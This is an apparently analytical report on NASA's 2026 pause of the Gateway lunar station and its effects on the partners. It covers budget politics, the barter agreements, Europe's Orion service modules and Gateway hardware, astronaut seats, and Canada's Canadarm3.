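The administration seems to have accepted that it could not redirect the Gateway money to a lunar base on its own. Under the White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027*, released on 3 April 2026, ten days after the pause, NASA would "work with the Congress to repurpose Gateway funding" for the base and other priorities.

NASA needs the Gateway money for the base, particularly in the early years. The request includes $175 million in new money for robotic missions to start the base, while the 2025 law sets aside $750 million for Gateway in the same year. But the full $2.6 billion for Gateway would cover about 13 per cent of the $20 billion that NASA plans to spend on the base over seven years.

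For a time, official documents were inconsistent about Gateway's future. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on 22 April, notes that NASA's regular request for 2027 no longer included Gateway. It also lists $750 million of the budget-law money as requested for Gateway that year, and describes a proposal to turn the programme into "a foundation for a future Moon base". NASA had not yet released its 2026 spending plan, so outsiders could not use it to check how the agency was spending the first $1.1 billion.

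The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill for NASA on 13 May. It rejected the overall cut for the second year running and kept NASA at $24.4 billion. It also strongly supported a permanent outpost on the Moon. According to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*, the committee prohibited NASA from moving money out of SLS until a commercial replacement has proved at least as capable, but the report's long list of highlights includes no similar protection for Gateway.

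On 12 November, a Senate subcommittee proposed a slightly higher total of $24.9 billion, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). None of the 2027 spending bills had become law by mid-November. NASA was running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December, and it was only possible that Congress would act on the authorization bill in the last weeks of the session. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to Smith's *What’s Happening in Space Policy November 15-21, 2026* (2026), so the new majority may have to decide what happens to the Gateway money. The 2025 wording appears to stand for now, so the law still reserves money for a station that NASA has stopped building.

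Congress's rescue of Gateway had lasted less than nine months. Congress can fund a programme and prevent NASA from spending the money on something else, but NASA runs the programme, and its head answers to the president. Members of Congress may also change their minds. The House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accuse NASA of carrying out the president's budget request during 2025 instead of the laws Congress had passed, which NASA's leaders denied. Their report is partisan, and its case studies concern other programmes. Pausing Gateway did not require a confrontation with Congress, because the senators best placed to defend the station preferred the Moon base.

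A rescue like this can even harm an ally. A partner that took the July 2025 vote as a guarantee had reason to keep spending on hardware for the station, and so had more to lose in March 2026. It would have done better to ask NASA during those months what its hardware and flights would be worth if the station did not go ahead. NASA had less bargaining power then, since Congress had just told it to build Gateway.

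### The pause and the agreements

Turner's article on the decision is titled *“Paused” Is Not a Contractual Term*, and “paused” is not a term in the Gateway memoranda either. The Japanese and Canadian texts let NASA either change its participation or leave on a year's notice.

NASA has not publicly announced any notice of termination, and its insistence that Gateway is not cancelled suggests that it has given none. Even if it had given notice on the day of the announcement, the memoranda would remain in force until at least 24 March 2027. They therefore still apply, and the pause is best understood as a change in NASA's participation.

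The partners can still claim "appropriate recognition" of their work after a change of this kind, but not after a formal American exit. NASA's commitment to provide flights also remains in place, although the astronauts have no station to visit.

The partners also have a better legal argument than they would after an ordinary budget cut, because NASA stopped work that Congress had already funded. NASA could reply that $2.6 billion was not enough to finish and run the station, or that it was unreasonable to continue given the faults in the hardware and the objections of the lander companies. The partners' argument is mainly useful in negotiations, and they may not want to press it even there, since they are asking NASA for places on its Moon missions.

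Without formal notice, a partner's main problem is that it doesn't know when its obligations end, so it can't plan to sell or convert its hardware. During a pause, it must still make reasonable efforts to build its parts for a station that may never exist. American companies with unfinished Gateway hardware and no confirmed new use for it have a similar problem. Turner describes their costs building up while they wait, with nothing to trigger a settlement.

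The pause is also hard to reverse. NASA plans to use Gateway's Power and Propulsion Element on a nuclear-powered flight to Mars by the end of 2028. Once that element launches, NASA would have to build another to resume the station as designed.

A partner that wants certainty sooner could give notice itself, but it would have to hand over any hardware the programme needs. The partner could argue that the programme needs nothing because no station is under construction. But NASA can argue that it still needs the parts as long as it says it might return to Gateway.

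## Europe's service module: a part Orion cannot fly without

NASA paused Gateway but kept Orion, so Europe kept one of its two roles in Artemis. Every Orion flight uses up a service module that only Europe makes, and NASA has no quick way to get one elsewhere. This puts Europe in a stronger position than a partner whose hardware NASA can do without, but it did not stop the White House from proposing in 2025 to retire Orion.

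### What the module does in flight

Airbus builds the service module in Bremen. Its background paper *Dream bigger. Go further* (2026) gives the module's launch weight as just over 13 tonnes, about three-fifths of Orion's total. The module carries 8.6 tonnes of fuel, along with the crew's water, oxygen and nitrogen. It also has four solar wings that generate electricity, and it keeps the ship at the right temperature.

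The module has 33 engines. One main engine makes large changes in speed, eight auxiliary engines correct the orbit and can stand in for the main one, and 24 small thrusters turn the ship, according to ESA's *Europa impulsa la misión Artemis II a la Luna* (2026). On Artemis II, the main engine fired about 25 hours after launch to send the crew towards the Moon. The burn was precise enough to make two planned course corrections unnecessary, according to ESA's *European Service Module team meets Artemis II crew* (2026). Engineers from ESA and Airbus monitored the module around the clock from the Netherlands.

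Without the service module, the crew would have no main engine, no solar power and no supply of air and water for the journey. The module separates from the crew module shortly before splashdown and burns up in the atmosphere, so NASA needs a new one for each mission. By contrast, Canada's arm and the Emirati airlock would each have been delivered once, and NASA would then have had the hardware in orbit.

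### A space station bill paid in spacecraft

Europe owed NASA its share of the space station's common running costs. In 2012, ESA agreed to build service modules for Orion, the first three of which would count towards that debt. European Spaceflight's May 2025 news report, *ESA Chief Responds to Proposed NASA Budget Cuts*, describes this arrangement.

Airbus already had much of the experience it needed, because it had built the five European cargo ships that supplied the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015. Still, Airbus says NASA had never before let a company from outside the United States build a mission-critical part of an American crewed spacecraft.

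The Gateway agreement of October 2020 extended the arrangement. NASA announced then that ESA would provide two more service modules as well as its parts of the station. ESA ordered three in February 2021. Reports from the time, cited by European Spaceflight, said that one would again go towards station costs, while the other two, together with Europe's Gateway hardware, would be exchanged for three flights by European astronauts. In Airbus's announcement of the order, ESA's exploration director, David Parker, said these contributions were "guaranteeing seats for ESA astronauts".

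Europe's risk depends on what it receives in exchange for a module. When a module settles station costs, Europe is already receiving the service, and ESA appears to get its credit on delivery, whether or not NASA ever flies the module. When Europe trades a module for a future seat, it has to wait for NASA to provide its half of the exchange.

### The account, module by module

ESA has not published a complete price list, so these costs come from contract values and estimates. The contract for the third module was worth around €250 million, according to ASDNews' *Airbus Wins ESA Contract to Construct Third European Service Module* (2020). The contract for the fourth, fifth and sixth was worth €650 million. De Selding's *ESA buys 3 service modules for NASA’s Orion crew-transport vehicle* reports that about €630 million of this was for the modules themselves, or €210 million each. That was about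 16 per cent less than ESA had paid for the last module it bought singly.

Airbus puts ESA's total investment in Orion at about €2 billion. Subtracting the two contracts leaves roughly €1.1 billion for designing and testing the module, building the first two units, and any other costs the total includes. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded and may use different years' prices.

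| Module | Mission | What it pays for | Cost | Delivery to NASA | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artemis I | Station costs | Part of the €1.1 billion (estimate) | November 2018 | November 2022 |
| 2 | Artemis II | Station costs | Part of the €1.1 billion (estimate) | October 2021 | April 2026 |
| 3 | Artemis III | Station costs | About €250 million | August 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
| 4 | Artemis IV | See below | About €210 million | Late 2025 | Planned for 2028 |
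| 5 | Artemis V | See below | About €210 million | Planned for 2027 | Planned for 2028 |
| 6 | Spare or a later mission | See below | About €210 million | Planned for 2028 | No date |

ESA has delivered four of the six modules under contract, and NASA has flown two. One of modules 4 to 6 is for station costs and the other two are for seats, but the reports do not specify which.

### Three modules without a ship

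The 2025 proposal to retire Orion after Artemis III would have left service modules 4, 5 and 6 without a spacecraft. ESA had ordered them more than four years earlier, and Airbus was within months of finishing the fourth. The €650 million contract is a reasonable measure of what was at risk, although ESA might have saved some of the money by stopping work on the fifth and sixth.

Europe would still have received some of what it was owed. European Spaceflight judged that ESA had mostly secured its contribution to the International Space Station's costs until the station's planned retirement in 2030. The modules meant to be exchanged for seats were in a worse position, because the same proposal would have ended both Orion and Gateway, the station the astronauts were to visit.

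The sums were small for ESA as a whole. Aschbacher later estimated that exploration work with NASA accounts for about 5 per cent of ESA's budget, according to Agence Europe, and played down the financial effect of the changes to Artemis. But work on the service module is concentrated in 20 main contractors and more than a hundred suppliers in Europe, and a cancellation would have hurt some of them much more than it would have hurt ESA.

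Congress funded further Orion flights in July 2025, and Airbus (2025) announced in November that the fourth module was ready to leave Bremen. But that month ESA planned to pause production after six modules, enough for the five Artemis missions then funded and one spare, according to SpaceNews' *ESA members to decide on Europes future in space at ministerial conference*.

European Spaceflight's *ESA to Repurpose European Service Module and Earth Return Orbiter* reports that ESA also proposed a study on turning the module into an "autonomous modular cargo tug", which would move freight through space without a crew. The present module works only as part of Orion, so ESA would have to pay to convert it and then find missions that needed a tug. The salvage value of a surplus module is unknown.

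### What the 2026 plan needs

NASA's revised plan uses Orion for the 2027 test flight in Earth orbit and for both landings in 2028. These missions need modules 3, 4 and 5. Module 6 would be available as a spare or for a later flight.

The changes have made some extra work for Europe. Airbus built the third module for a trip to the Moon, but it now has to operate in low Earth orbit. Aschbacher told Gatti (2026), in *ESA to decide by June on Europe’s Gateway contributions*, that the module would need adaptations but that he did not expect major difficulties. ESA assumed that its engineers could do the work in the United States, where the module already was. Aschbacher also said that the fourth module might need changes, depending on NASA's new mission design, because NASA had cancelled the upgraded rocket that was to launch it.

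The fifth module has a tight schedule. The first two reached NASA at least four years before they flew, though delays elsewhere in Artemis explain much of the wait. If Airbus ships the fifth in 2027 as planned, NASA will have less than two years to test it, attach it to Orion and launch it by the end of 2028. A serious delay in Bremen could hold up the second landing. When NASA updated its plans in October 2026, it still aimed to make the first landing in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

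Europe's role after the sixth module is uncertain. ESA's member states authorised modules 7, 8 and 9 in November 2022, and Airbus (2023) said it was finalising its offer, but the company still listed only six under contract three years later. By November 2026, ESA was again looking to order more modules to deepen cooperation with the United States, according to Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases*.

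New service modules would prolong NASA's dependence on Europe, but they might also be a riskier form of payment than the early ones. Once the International Space Station closes, Europe will have no station running costs for the modules to offset. Unless ESA finds another bill to settle this way, it will be supplying hardware in return for promises of future flights.

### Does being essential protect a contributor?

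NASA would struggle to replace the service module in time for its current missions. ESA and Airbus delivered the first module about six years after the 2012 agreement. The fourth took nearly five years from contract to completion, even though the design was finished. An American company might work faster, but it would have to match the module to Orion and show that it was safe for a crew. NASA has no second supplier of service modules, whereas it has two companies developing lunar landers and can wait for tests to show which is better.

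Supplying an essential part makes it hard for the lead country to drop that part and carry on with the mission, but the lead country can still cancel the mission or change the vehicle. Europe's service module was therefore safe as long as NASA wanted Orion. In March 2026, NASA stopped work on Gateway, where Europe's parts were optional for a landing, and kept Orion. That seems to support the idea that building an essential part protects Europe, but NASA would have had the same reason to keep Orion if an American company had built the service module, because it needed a way to get astronauts to the Moon by 2028.

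In May 2025, the White House proposed replacing Orion with a commercial alternative. Orion's need for a European module was no obstacle, since the replacement would not need one. Congress then saved Orion through a law that did not mention the foreign partners. Europe benefited because its module was part of a system with strong American supporters, including the companies that build the rocket and the crew module. It is hard to say whether Europe's role helped their case.

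Dependence can also encourage the lead country to look for a replacement. When Russia joined the International Space Station, Congress repeatedly tried and failed to keep it off the critical path, according to Cline and colleagues. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA relied on Russian Soyuz capsules to carry its astronauts to the station. It paid American companies to develop alternatives, and when SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020, Russia lost most of the leverage it had held for nine years.

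The White House's main complaint in 2025 was the cost of the rocket that launches Orion. There is little sign that Washington wants to replace Orion because part of it is European. But whatever the motive, replacing Orion with a cheaper commercial spacecraft would end US dependence on Europe's service module, and Europe would lose its role.

Europe's bargaining power was also limited because it had already committed the first six modules to cover station costs and flights to Gateway, so ESA could not offer them again in exchange for a Moon landing. "To have Europeans on the moon, we need a currency," an official told SpaceNews in November 2025, referring to Argonaut, a cargo lander that ESA hoped to trade for places on the surface. When Aschbacher was in Florida for the launch of Artemis II, which depended on a European module, he was still asking what "countervalue" Europe would have to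 bring to turn its Gateway seats into surface seats, The Standard reported.

NASA has since given an ESA astronaut a place on Artemis III. SpaceNews' *ESA astronaut assignment on Artemis 3 part of negotiations* describes the assignment as part of wider talks on the partners' revised roles. Controlling a part NASA needs may well have helped Europe in those talks, but neither side has said so.

### What withholding modules would achieve

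If ESA refused to deliver more modules until NASA promised it seats on the lunar surface, NASA could still prepare for the 2027 test flight and the first landing, because modules 3 and 4 are already in Florida. The refusal would threaten the second landing, which needs module 5, and any flight that needed module 6. If Washington's priority is to land before China, Europe has already delivered the modules that matter most to that goal.

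ESA could cause NASA problems sooner by withdrawing its engineers. NASA needs them to help adapt the third service module for Earth orbit and to support the flights. But withdrawing them would disrupt a crewed mission on which a European is due to fly as pilot.

At best, Europe would get firmer terms for its seats while NASA was short of time. It would risk a good deal in return:

- It could lose the credit that modules 5 and 6 were meant to earn. If one of them is the module for station costs, ESA would have to settle that part of its bill in another way.
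- It would be left with two modules, worth about €420 million at the contract price, that no other spacecraft can use.
- NASA could accuse it of breaking the Gateway agreement. A deliberate refusal to hand over finished hardware would be difficult to defend as "reasonable efforts", if Europe's text matches the Japanese and Canadian ones.
- Those in Washington who want a commercial replacement for Orion would have a new argument for it.

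Making the threat would therefore be more useful than carrying it out. It would work only while NASA had no alternative, and Europe would have to make it before delivering module 5.

No European official appears to have publicly suggested withholding modules. When the White House proposed to retire Orion, ESA said it was committed to being "a strong and desirable partner". After the pause, Aschbacher said ESA wanted to strengthen its own capability while remaining "a very strong partner to NASA", according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions*. ESA is now considering ordering more service modules for Orion while asking its member states to put some of the money freed by US decisions into European crew transport, Parsonson reports.

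## Europe's Gateway modules and three promised flights

Europe's other role in Artemis was to supply parts of Gateway, and the pause hurt Europe much more in this role. ESA was building two modules and a communications system for the station, and NASA had promised three flights in return. There is now no station for the hardware to join or the astronauts to visit. In June 2026, NASA gave a European a seat on a test flight in Earth orbit, but the two agencies have yet to agree on what the three promised flights are worth under the new plan.

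### What Europe was building

SpaceQ lists ESA's contributions under the 2020 memorandum, along with their original delivery dates. Apart from Orion's service modules, there were three:

- Lunar I-Hab, the station's second living module, was due in 2025.
- Lunar View, the refuelling and storage module, was due in 2027.
- Lunar Link, a radio system for communicating with the lunar surface, was due in 2023 together with HALO, the station's first living quarters.

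All three were running years late by 2026, as was the American core that they were to join.

European companies also worked on HALO, which Northrop Grumman was building for NASA, but this work was outside the barter. Thales Alenia Space built the module's structure in Turin, and Airbus was supplying the system that manages its electrical power. Both were suppliers to the American side, so their work earned Europe income but no seats.

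For the same reason, a company with unfinished work on HALO has to seek payment from its American customer, while a company with unfinished work on I-Hab has to seek it from ESA.

### Money and progress at the time of the pause

The Gateway projects cost Europe "hundreds of millions of euros", with large contracts going to Thales Alenia Space, Airbus, Redwire and Beyond Gravity, according to Payload's *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag*. This rough estimate seems to include work on HALO, and it does not separate money already paid from money still owed under contracts.

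Europe was to earn its three flights by supplying the Gateway hardware and two service modules. The service modules alone cost more than €400 million. Even if the Gateway hardware cost only €200 million, each seat cost Europe more than €200 million. Most of that money went to European companies, which keep the skills and experience they gained. Europe loses the use of the Gateway hardware and, unless NASA replaces them, the three flights.

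Some of the European hardware was built by the spring of 2026 and some was still in development, The Standard reported. In June, ESA had yet to hold I-Hab's critical design review, at which engineers check that a detailed design is ready for full-scale manufacturing. The slow progress probably limited Europe's losses, because ESA had not yet paid for most of the manufacturing when NASA stopped.

The suppliers had little warning. Airbus told Payload that it formally learned of the pause from NASA's presentation. Others hoped that Congress would save the station a second time. A spokesperson for Beyond Gravity, which makes network electronics for Gateway, said the company would wait for the final decision and that the change still needed congressional approval, but NASA stopped work without waiting for it.

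### Flights to the station, not to the surface

NASA's agreement with ESA was for "three astronaut flights to Gateway", according to The Standard. It did not promise a landing. By May 2025, NASA had confirmed the first two seats for Artemis IV and V, and ESA was trying to negotiate a landing for the third astronaut, according to European Spaceflight. When NASA paused the station, Europe therefore had no agreement on the one landing it was hoping for.

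At an ESA ministerial conference in November 2025, Aschbacher announced that the seats would go to astronauts from Germany, France and Italy, with the German flying first. Germany's two candidates, Alexander Gerst and Matthias Maurer, had both made clear that they wanted to go. Four months later, none of the three countries could still expect a flight.

Aschbacher now wants to exchange the Gateway seats for seats to the lunar surface. On the day Artemis II launched, he said the open questions included how many seats Europe would get and on what conditions.

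He is asking for something better than NASA promised. The closest replacement for a flight to Gateway would be a seat on an Orion that stays in lunar orbit while other astronauts land. A landing is worth more than that, so NASA has a reason to ask Europe to contribute more.

Europe has a good reply, however, because it was providing service modules as part of the exchange for seats, and NASA still plans to fly those modules. At least one of the two that NASA needs for its 2028 landings was meant to be exchanged for seats. NASA would be keeping part of Europe's side of the exchange while withdrawing the seats.

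### What ESA decided to do with the hardware

ESA had some time to prepare for this. In May 2025, when the White House first proposed ending Gateway, ESA said it and its member states would assess "alternative scenarios" for its programmes. Congress then voted to finish the station, which made a fallback look less urgent. Thirteen months later, ESA was still studying what else it could do with the hardware.

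ESA's first decisions came on 17 June 2026, after a meeting of the ESA Council, the agency's governing body of member states. European Spaceflight reported that Daniel Neuenschwander, ESA's director of human and robotic exploration, said work on I-Hab would continue until its critical design review, after which ESA would assess whether it could find another use for the module. ESA would "slow down the pace of activities" on Lunar View but keep the technologies it needs for deep space exploration. It would also study whether Lunar Link could work as a separate communications system, possibly as part of Moonlight, its planned constellation of communications and navigation satellites around the Moon.

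ESA has reasons to finish designing I-Hab. The work keeps an experienced team together, and ESA can still stop before it has to pay for full-scale manufacturing. NASA has also not ended the Gateway agreement, so Europe probably still has a duty to make reasonable efforts on its parts. But the design under review is for a module in orbit, so if ESA later decides to put I-Hab on the Moon, its engineers will have to redo some of the work that ESA is paying for now.

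Lunar View's prospects look worse. Its main job was to refuel and supply a station that NASA is no longer building, and ESA seems to be trying harder to keep the expertise gained from the module than to keep the module itself.

Lunar Link is probably the easiest of the three to reuse, because NASA's base and robotic landers will need to communicate with or without a station. But it was designed as part of Gateway, so it would need a satellite to carry, power and point it.

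### Turning an orbital module into a surface one

When NASA paused Gateway, it said it would reuse suitable equipment for the Moon base. Payload called this a "nonstarter" for some elements because their builders designed them to float freely in microgravity. Getting a living module like I-Hab to the lunar surface would be the first difficulty.

The module would need a cargo lander large enough to carry it. The Moon has no air for parachutes, so the lander would have to brake with its engines all the way down. Engineers would also need a way to unload the module, or they would have to design it to stay on top of the lander and give the crew a way to climb up to it.

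The shell is strong enough to survive a rocket launch, but on the Moon it would have to take loads in new places. It would rest on legs or a frame and carry its own weight, at one-sixth of Earth's gravity, for years. The interior would need a new layout, because astronauts in orbit can use every wall and the ceiling, but on the Moon they need a floor and equipment within reach. Water and air also circulate differently under gravity, so engineers would have to test the life-support system again and perhaps change it.

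Power and temperature are also harder to manage on the surface. Gateway's orbit would have kept it in sunlight almost all the time, and I-Hab would have drawn its electricity from the station's large solar arrays. Near the lunar poles, where NASA wants to build, a site can be dark for days or longer. The module would need another source of power, enough heating to survive the dark, and radiators that still work beside ground warmed by the Sun. I-Hab has docking ports for spacecraft, but a surface crew also needs an airlock for going outside and seals that can withstand the Moon's abrasive dust.

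I-Hab would need so many changes that ESA might find it cheaper to build a new surface module that reuses some of its equipment. I-Hab's hardware may be worth more on another space station. Redwire is developing I-Hab's docking mechanism, and its president of civil and international space, Mike Gold, told Payload that the company could use it in low Earth orbit if ESA chose to go there.

ESA has asked two teams, led by the European companies Airbus and OHB, to study a European-led outpost in Earth orbit, according to GeekRadar's *What ESA’s proposed €100 million would buy for European crewed spaceflight* (2026). ESA has not said that I-Hab would be part of it, and an outpost in Earth orbit would not restore Europe's flights to the Moon.

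### Parmitano's seat on Artemis III

On 9 June 2026, NASA named Luca Parmitano as pilot of Artemis III. He has spent 366 days in orbit, made six spacewalks and commanded the International Space Station. The mission, due in mid-2027, will test in low Earth orbit whether Orion can dock with prototype landers from Blue Origin and SpaceX, so Parmitano will not go near the Moon.

Neither agency has said publicly whether NASA has now provided one of the three promised flights, and the evidence is mixed.

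Aschbacher's statements suggest that it has not. He told the German news agency dpa that a German would still be the first European on an Artemis flight to the Moon, because Artemis III is a test in Earth orbit. He also said that NASA had specifically wanted a test pilot and that Parmitano is the only one in ESA's astronaut corps. Newswav's *Italian to become first European astronaut on NASA's Artemis mission* reports both remarks. If the German, French and Italian order still holds, ESA must regard Parmitano's flight as an extra.

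However, The Space Review reported that Aschbacher has also said the assignment was part of the negotiations over Gateway. According to Space Daily, the agencies still had not settled it two weeks before the announcement, which suggests that they bargained over it. NASA could therefore argue that it has already given Europe something for its lost flights. The Japanese and Canadian memoranda also require "appropriate recognition" when NASA changes its role, and a prominent seat could count as that. If Europe's agreement has the same clause, NASA could say it has begun to comply.

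The seat probably does not count as one of the three promised flights, but ESA probably gave something in return for it. Before the mission flies, ESA would be wise to get NASA's written view on whether three flights remain outstanding or two, since each seat represents more than €200 million of hardware.

The assignment also moved Italy from third in line among member states to the first European seat on any Artemis mission, as European Spaceflight's *Italy Skips Crew Allocation Queue Thanks to Astronaut’s Test Pilot Experience* describes. ESA can share out seats fairly among the countries that paid for them, but NASA chose this crew to suit its own mission. Italy has since made a separate deal with NASA for two landings, while Germany and France are still waiting for ESA to renegotiate theirs.

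ESA sees Artemis III as a step towards a landing, according to Aviation Week's *ESA Seeks European Footprints On The Moon After Artemis III* (2026). Aschbacher told TVP World in June that talks on the astronaut flights looked "very, very promising". By early December, Europe still had no publicly announced agreement on surface seats through ESA.

### The case for a European crew ship

The pause strengthened Aschbacher's existing argument that Europe should be able to launch its own astronauts. In June, three months after NASA stopped work on Gateway, he gave a speech asking whether Europeans would "pilot" or be "merely passengers." The US also gave up on Mars Sample Return, another joint project, and Jones cites both cancellations as evidence of how much Europe's plans depend on American decisions.

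Aschbacher estimates that a European crew system would cost €10 billion over ten years, while buying flights from foreign providers would cost €5 billion. He argues that most of the €5 billion would go to foreign industry, and that Europe would still need permission for missions it did not control. EconoTimes' *ESA Member States to Consider Europe’s Astronaut Options in Rome* (2026) points out that the two figures may not cover the same capabilities. If they are comparable, a European system would cost about €500 million a year more than buying seats.

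ESA officials argue for paying the difference because the price of foreign seats is becoming harder to predict and Europe cannot be sure anyone will offer them, according to News.at's *Europas Raumfahrt hofft auf „Go“ für eigene Astronautenmission 2036* (2026). ESA now puts the cost at about €9 billion by 2036. It estimates that the programme could support 26,000 jobs and return about €8 billion to European treasuries. The jobs and revenue estimates are less persuasive than the argument about access, because they come from the agency that wants the money, and governments would also collect taxes if they spent the same sum on something else.

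Running costs could also be high. MoveTheNeedle.news' *The engineering behind Europe’s push for independent human spaceflight* (2026) notes that control centres, recovery crews and safety-certified hardware are expensive even if a capsule rarely flies. If private space stations are late or few other customers want to fly, ESA might have to cover all of these costs itself. Europe cancelled an earlier crewed vehicle, the Hermes spaceplane, in 1992.

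### The case for staying with NASA

Europe has no crew ship and, on ESA's own schedule, will not have one before 2036, so until then its astronauts can fly only with someone else. Even a successful European programme would not replace the lost Gateway seats, because the proposed vehicle would go to low Earth orbit. Wicho (2026), in *La Agencia Espacial Europea quiere poner en marcha un ambicioso plan*, observes that ESA must still reach an agreement with NASA to put Europeans on the Moon.

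ESA's member states accepted this division at a summit in Paris on 9 September, where they endorsed a plan for more autonomy in low Earth orbit and a mixture of international cooperation and "targeted autonomy" at the Moon, according to ESA's *A call to boost European space exploration* (2026). Aschbacher said Europe would remain "a reliable partner".

Being able to launch its own astronauts into Earth orbit might still help Europe in its dealings with NASA. Europe would have less to lose when an American programme ended, and it would have a service to trade. But the benefit would come slowly and be limited while Europe depended on others for a destination. The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, several years before a European capsule could fly. ESA is studying its own outpost and has signed a letter of intent with Starlab, which is developing a commercial station.

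### The decision in Rome

When ESA's ministers meet on 15 December, the agency will ask them to redirect €260 million that they have already approved for other work. About €100 million of this would pay for studies of a crew vehicle and early work on its technology, GeekRadar reports. That is roughly 1 per cent of what the vehicle might cost. Other priorities include robotic missions to the lunar surface with Japan.

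Wicho traces the €260 million to three American decisions: ending Gateway, ending Mars Sample Return, and committing to provide a launch for Europe's Rosalind Franklin Mars rover. The launch commitment saved ESA money. Gateway therefore accounts for only part of the total, and that part is money ESA no longer needs to spend on the station, not compensation for what Europe has already spent.

A vote in favour would not commit Europe to building anything. ESA (2026) describes the Rome meeting as a step towards decisions on programmes and funding, which its next full ministerial conference would take in 2028, and expects only preparatory work before then. NASA hopes to make its first new Moon landing, and perhaps its second, by the end of 2028. For Europeans to take part in the early landings, ESA will have to agree terms with NASA while its own crew ship is still a study.

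## Canada's robotic arm: one flight made, one left without a destination

NASA promised Canada two flights in return for Canadarm3, a robotic arm for Gateway. The first was a seat on Artemis II, which did not need the station, and Jeremy Hansen flew on it a week after NASA announced that it was pausing Gateway. The second was a flight to Gateway itself. Canada still has a claim to that flight, but the flight has no destination. Canada is also still paying the manufacturer, MDA Space, under a contract for the arm, even though there is no longer a station to install it on.

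### What Canadarm3 was to do

Canadarm3 is a pair of robotic arms and the software and control rooms to run them. *Canada Joins NASA's Lunar Gateway Station Project with 'Canadarm3' Robotic Arm* describes a large arm for repairs and spacewalk support and a smaller one for more delicate work. The Canadian Space Agency (2022) also expected the system to inspect the station and catch visiting spacecraft. Gateway would have had no crew most of the time, so the arms had to do much of this without an astronaut at the controls. All operations would be run from Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada begins detailed design, construction and testing of Canadarm3 for Gateway* (2024).

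The large arm would have moved around the station by anchoring itself to fittings on the modules. MDA was also designing these fittings, which would have supplied the arms with power and data. Canadarm3 therefore depended on other countries' modules for its repair work and its anchor points.

Canada has specialised in space robotics for more than forty years. The first Canadarm flew on 90 Space Shuttle missions from 1981, and its successor has worked on the International Space Station for 25 years (MDA Space, 2026). Robotics suits a country with a small space budget. The Canadian Space Agency planned to spend C$913.9 million in 2026–27, SpaceQ reported, which is less than 3 per cent of NASA's budget. That could not pay for a station or a crew ship, but Canada can supply one system that everyone else on a station needs.

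Canada also had an industrial plan. According to the Canadian Space Agency, the country's 2019 space strategy called Gateway a "key anchor program", a large, long project that would support many smaller ones. The government expected its spending on Canadarm3 to create and maintain more than 1,000 jobs over ten years. It also hoped MDA would sell related products, and by 2024 the developers of two planned commercial stations, Axiom Station and Starlab, had chosen Canadian robotics.

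### What it costs

Published totals for Canada's investment range from C$1 billion to C$2.05 billion because they cover different things.

The highest figure is the original commitment of C$2.05 billion (then US$1.56 billion) over 24 years, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Trudeau announces historic investments in Canada's space program* set out in 2019. It covers developing and operating the arm, as well as a programme to help smaller Canadian companies develop lunar technology.

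The C$1 billion figure is MDA's largest contract. Adding the other contracts that the government has announced for the system gives about C$1.33 billion:

| Work | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements (2020) | C$22.8 million | Canadian Space Agency |
| Preliminary and detailed design of the fittings | C$35.3 million | Canadian Space Agency |
| Preliminary design of the arms and some components (2022) | C$268.9 million | Canadian Space Agency |
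| Detailed design, construction and testing (2024) | C$999.8 million | Government of Canada |

In November 2026, Boucher put Canada's stake in Gateway and Canadarm3 at $1.68 billion. The figure is almost certainly in Canadian dollars, since in American dollars it would exceed the whole 2019 commitment. It is about C$350 million more than the combined value of the four contracts. The difference may include the agency's own costs and the C$76.5 million that Canada set aside in 2023 for science on Gateway.

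None of these totals is the amount Canada had spent when NASA paused the station. The largest contract runs until March 2030, according to SpaceNews, and was less than a third of the way through. If MDA had completed the three smaller contracts and was working through the large one at an even rate, Canada had spent roughly C$600 million on the system by March 2026. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because spending on such projects is rarely even.

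### What the treaty says about the flights

Article 7.1 of Canada's Gateway memorandum lists among NASA's tasks "one crew opportunity on Artemis II" and "one crew opportunity to the Gateway". The next item says that NASA may "potentially" provide more flights to the Gateway under other arrangements.

The wording on the first two flights is much firmer. Canada could hold NASA to a specific number of flights and, for the first, to a particular mission. If NASA had offered Hansen a seat on a later mission, Canada could have objected that this departed from the treaty. Flights left to later arrangements, as in Japan's memorandum, give a partner little more than a chance to negotiate. Even on Canada's first two flights, however, NASA owes only reasonable efforts.

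The treaty ties the second flight, unlike the first, to Gateway, which NASA has stopped building. The Canadian Space Agency's *Canada's role in Moon exploration* describes the deal as "two astronaut flights to the Moon", which is broader than the treaty's wording. NASA could argue that it promised this flight only to Gateway. Canada could reply that Gateway was to orbit the Moon, so a seat on another Orion mission to lunar orbit would provide much of what it was promised.

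NASA could also say that the second flight is not due yet, because Canada has not delivered an arm. Under the treaty, the timing of both flights must take into account "major CSA [Canadian Space Agency] milestones", the constraints of the programme and the availability of crew flights.

### Why the order of payment favoured Canada

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and Hansen became the first Canadian to fly around the Moon. The memorandum set a 2026 target for delivering the arm to Gateway, but MDA's contract now runs to 2030, so Hansen flew years before the arm could have reached orbit. Payload's *MDA Space Will ‘Repurpose’ Canadarm3 For Lunar Surface* describes his seat as "essentially paid for" by the Canadarm3 contract.

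This was unusual, since a partner in a barter normally builds its hardware before its astronauts fly. Canada had spent a great deal by April 2026, but it had also received half of its promised flights, which NASA cannot take back. NASA accepted some risk in return. If Canada had abandoned the arm after Hansen flew, NASA would have received only whatever hardware Canada had to hand over.

The choice of mission mattered at least as much as the date. Artemis II was a test of Orion and its rocket, which NASA had to fly whether or not it built a station. If the treaty had promised Canada two flights to Gateway, as Europe's agreement promised Europe three, Hansen would have had no claim to a seat on Artemis II, and Canada would now be trying to replace both flights.

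There was some luck in this too, since nobody knew in 2020 that NASA would pause Gateway a week before Artemis II launched. But from the start, the treaty entitled Canada to the first flight even if NASA changed its plans for the station.

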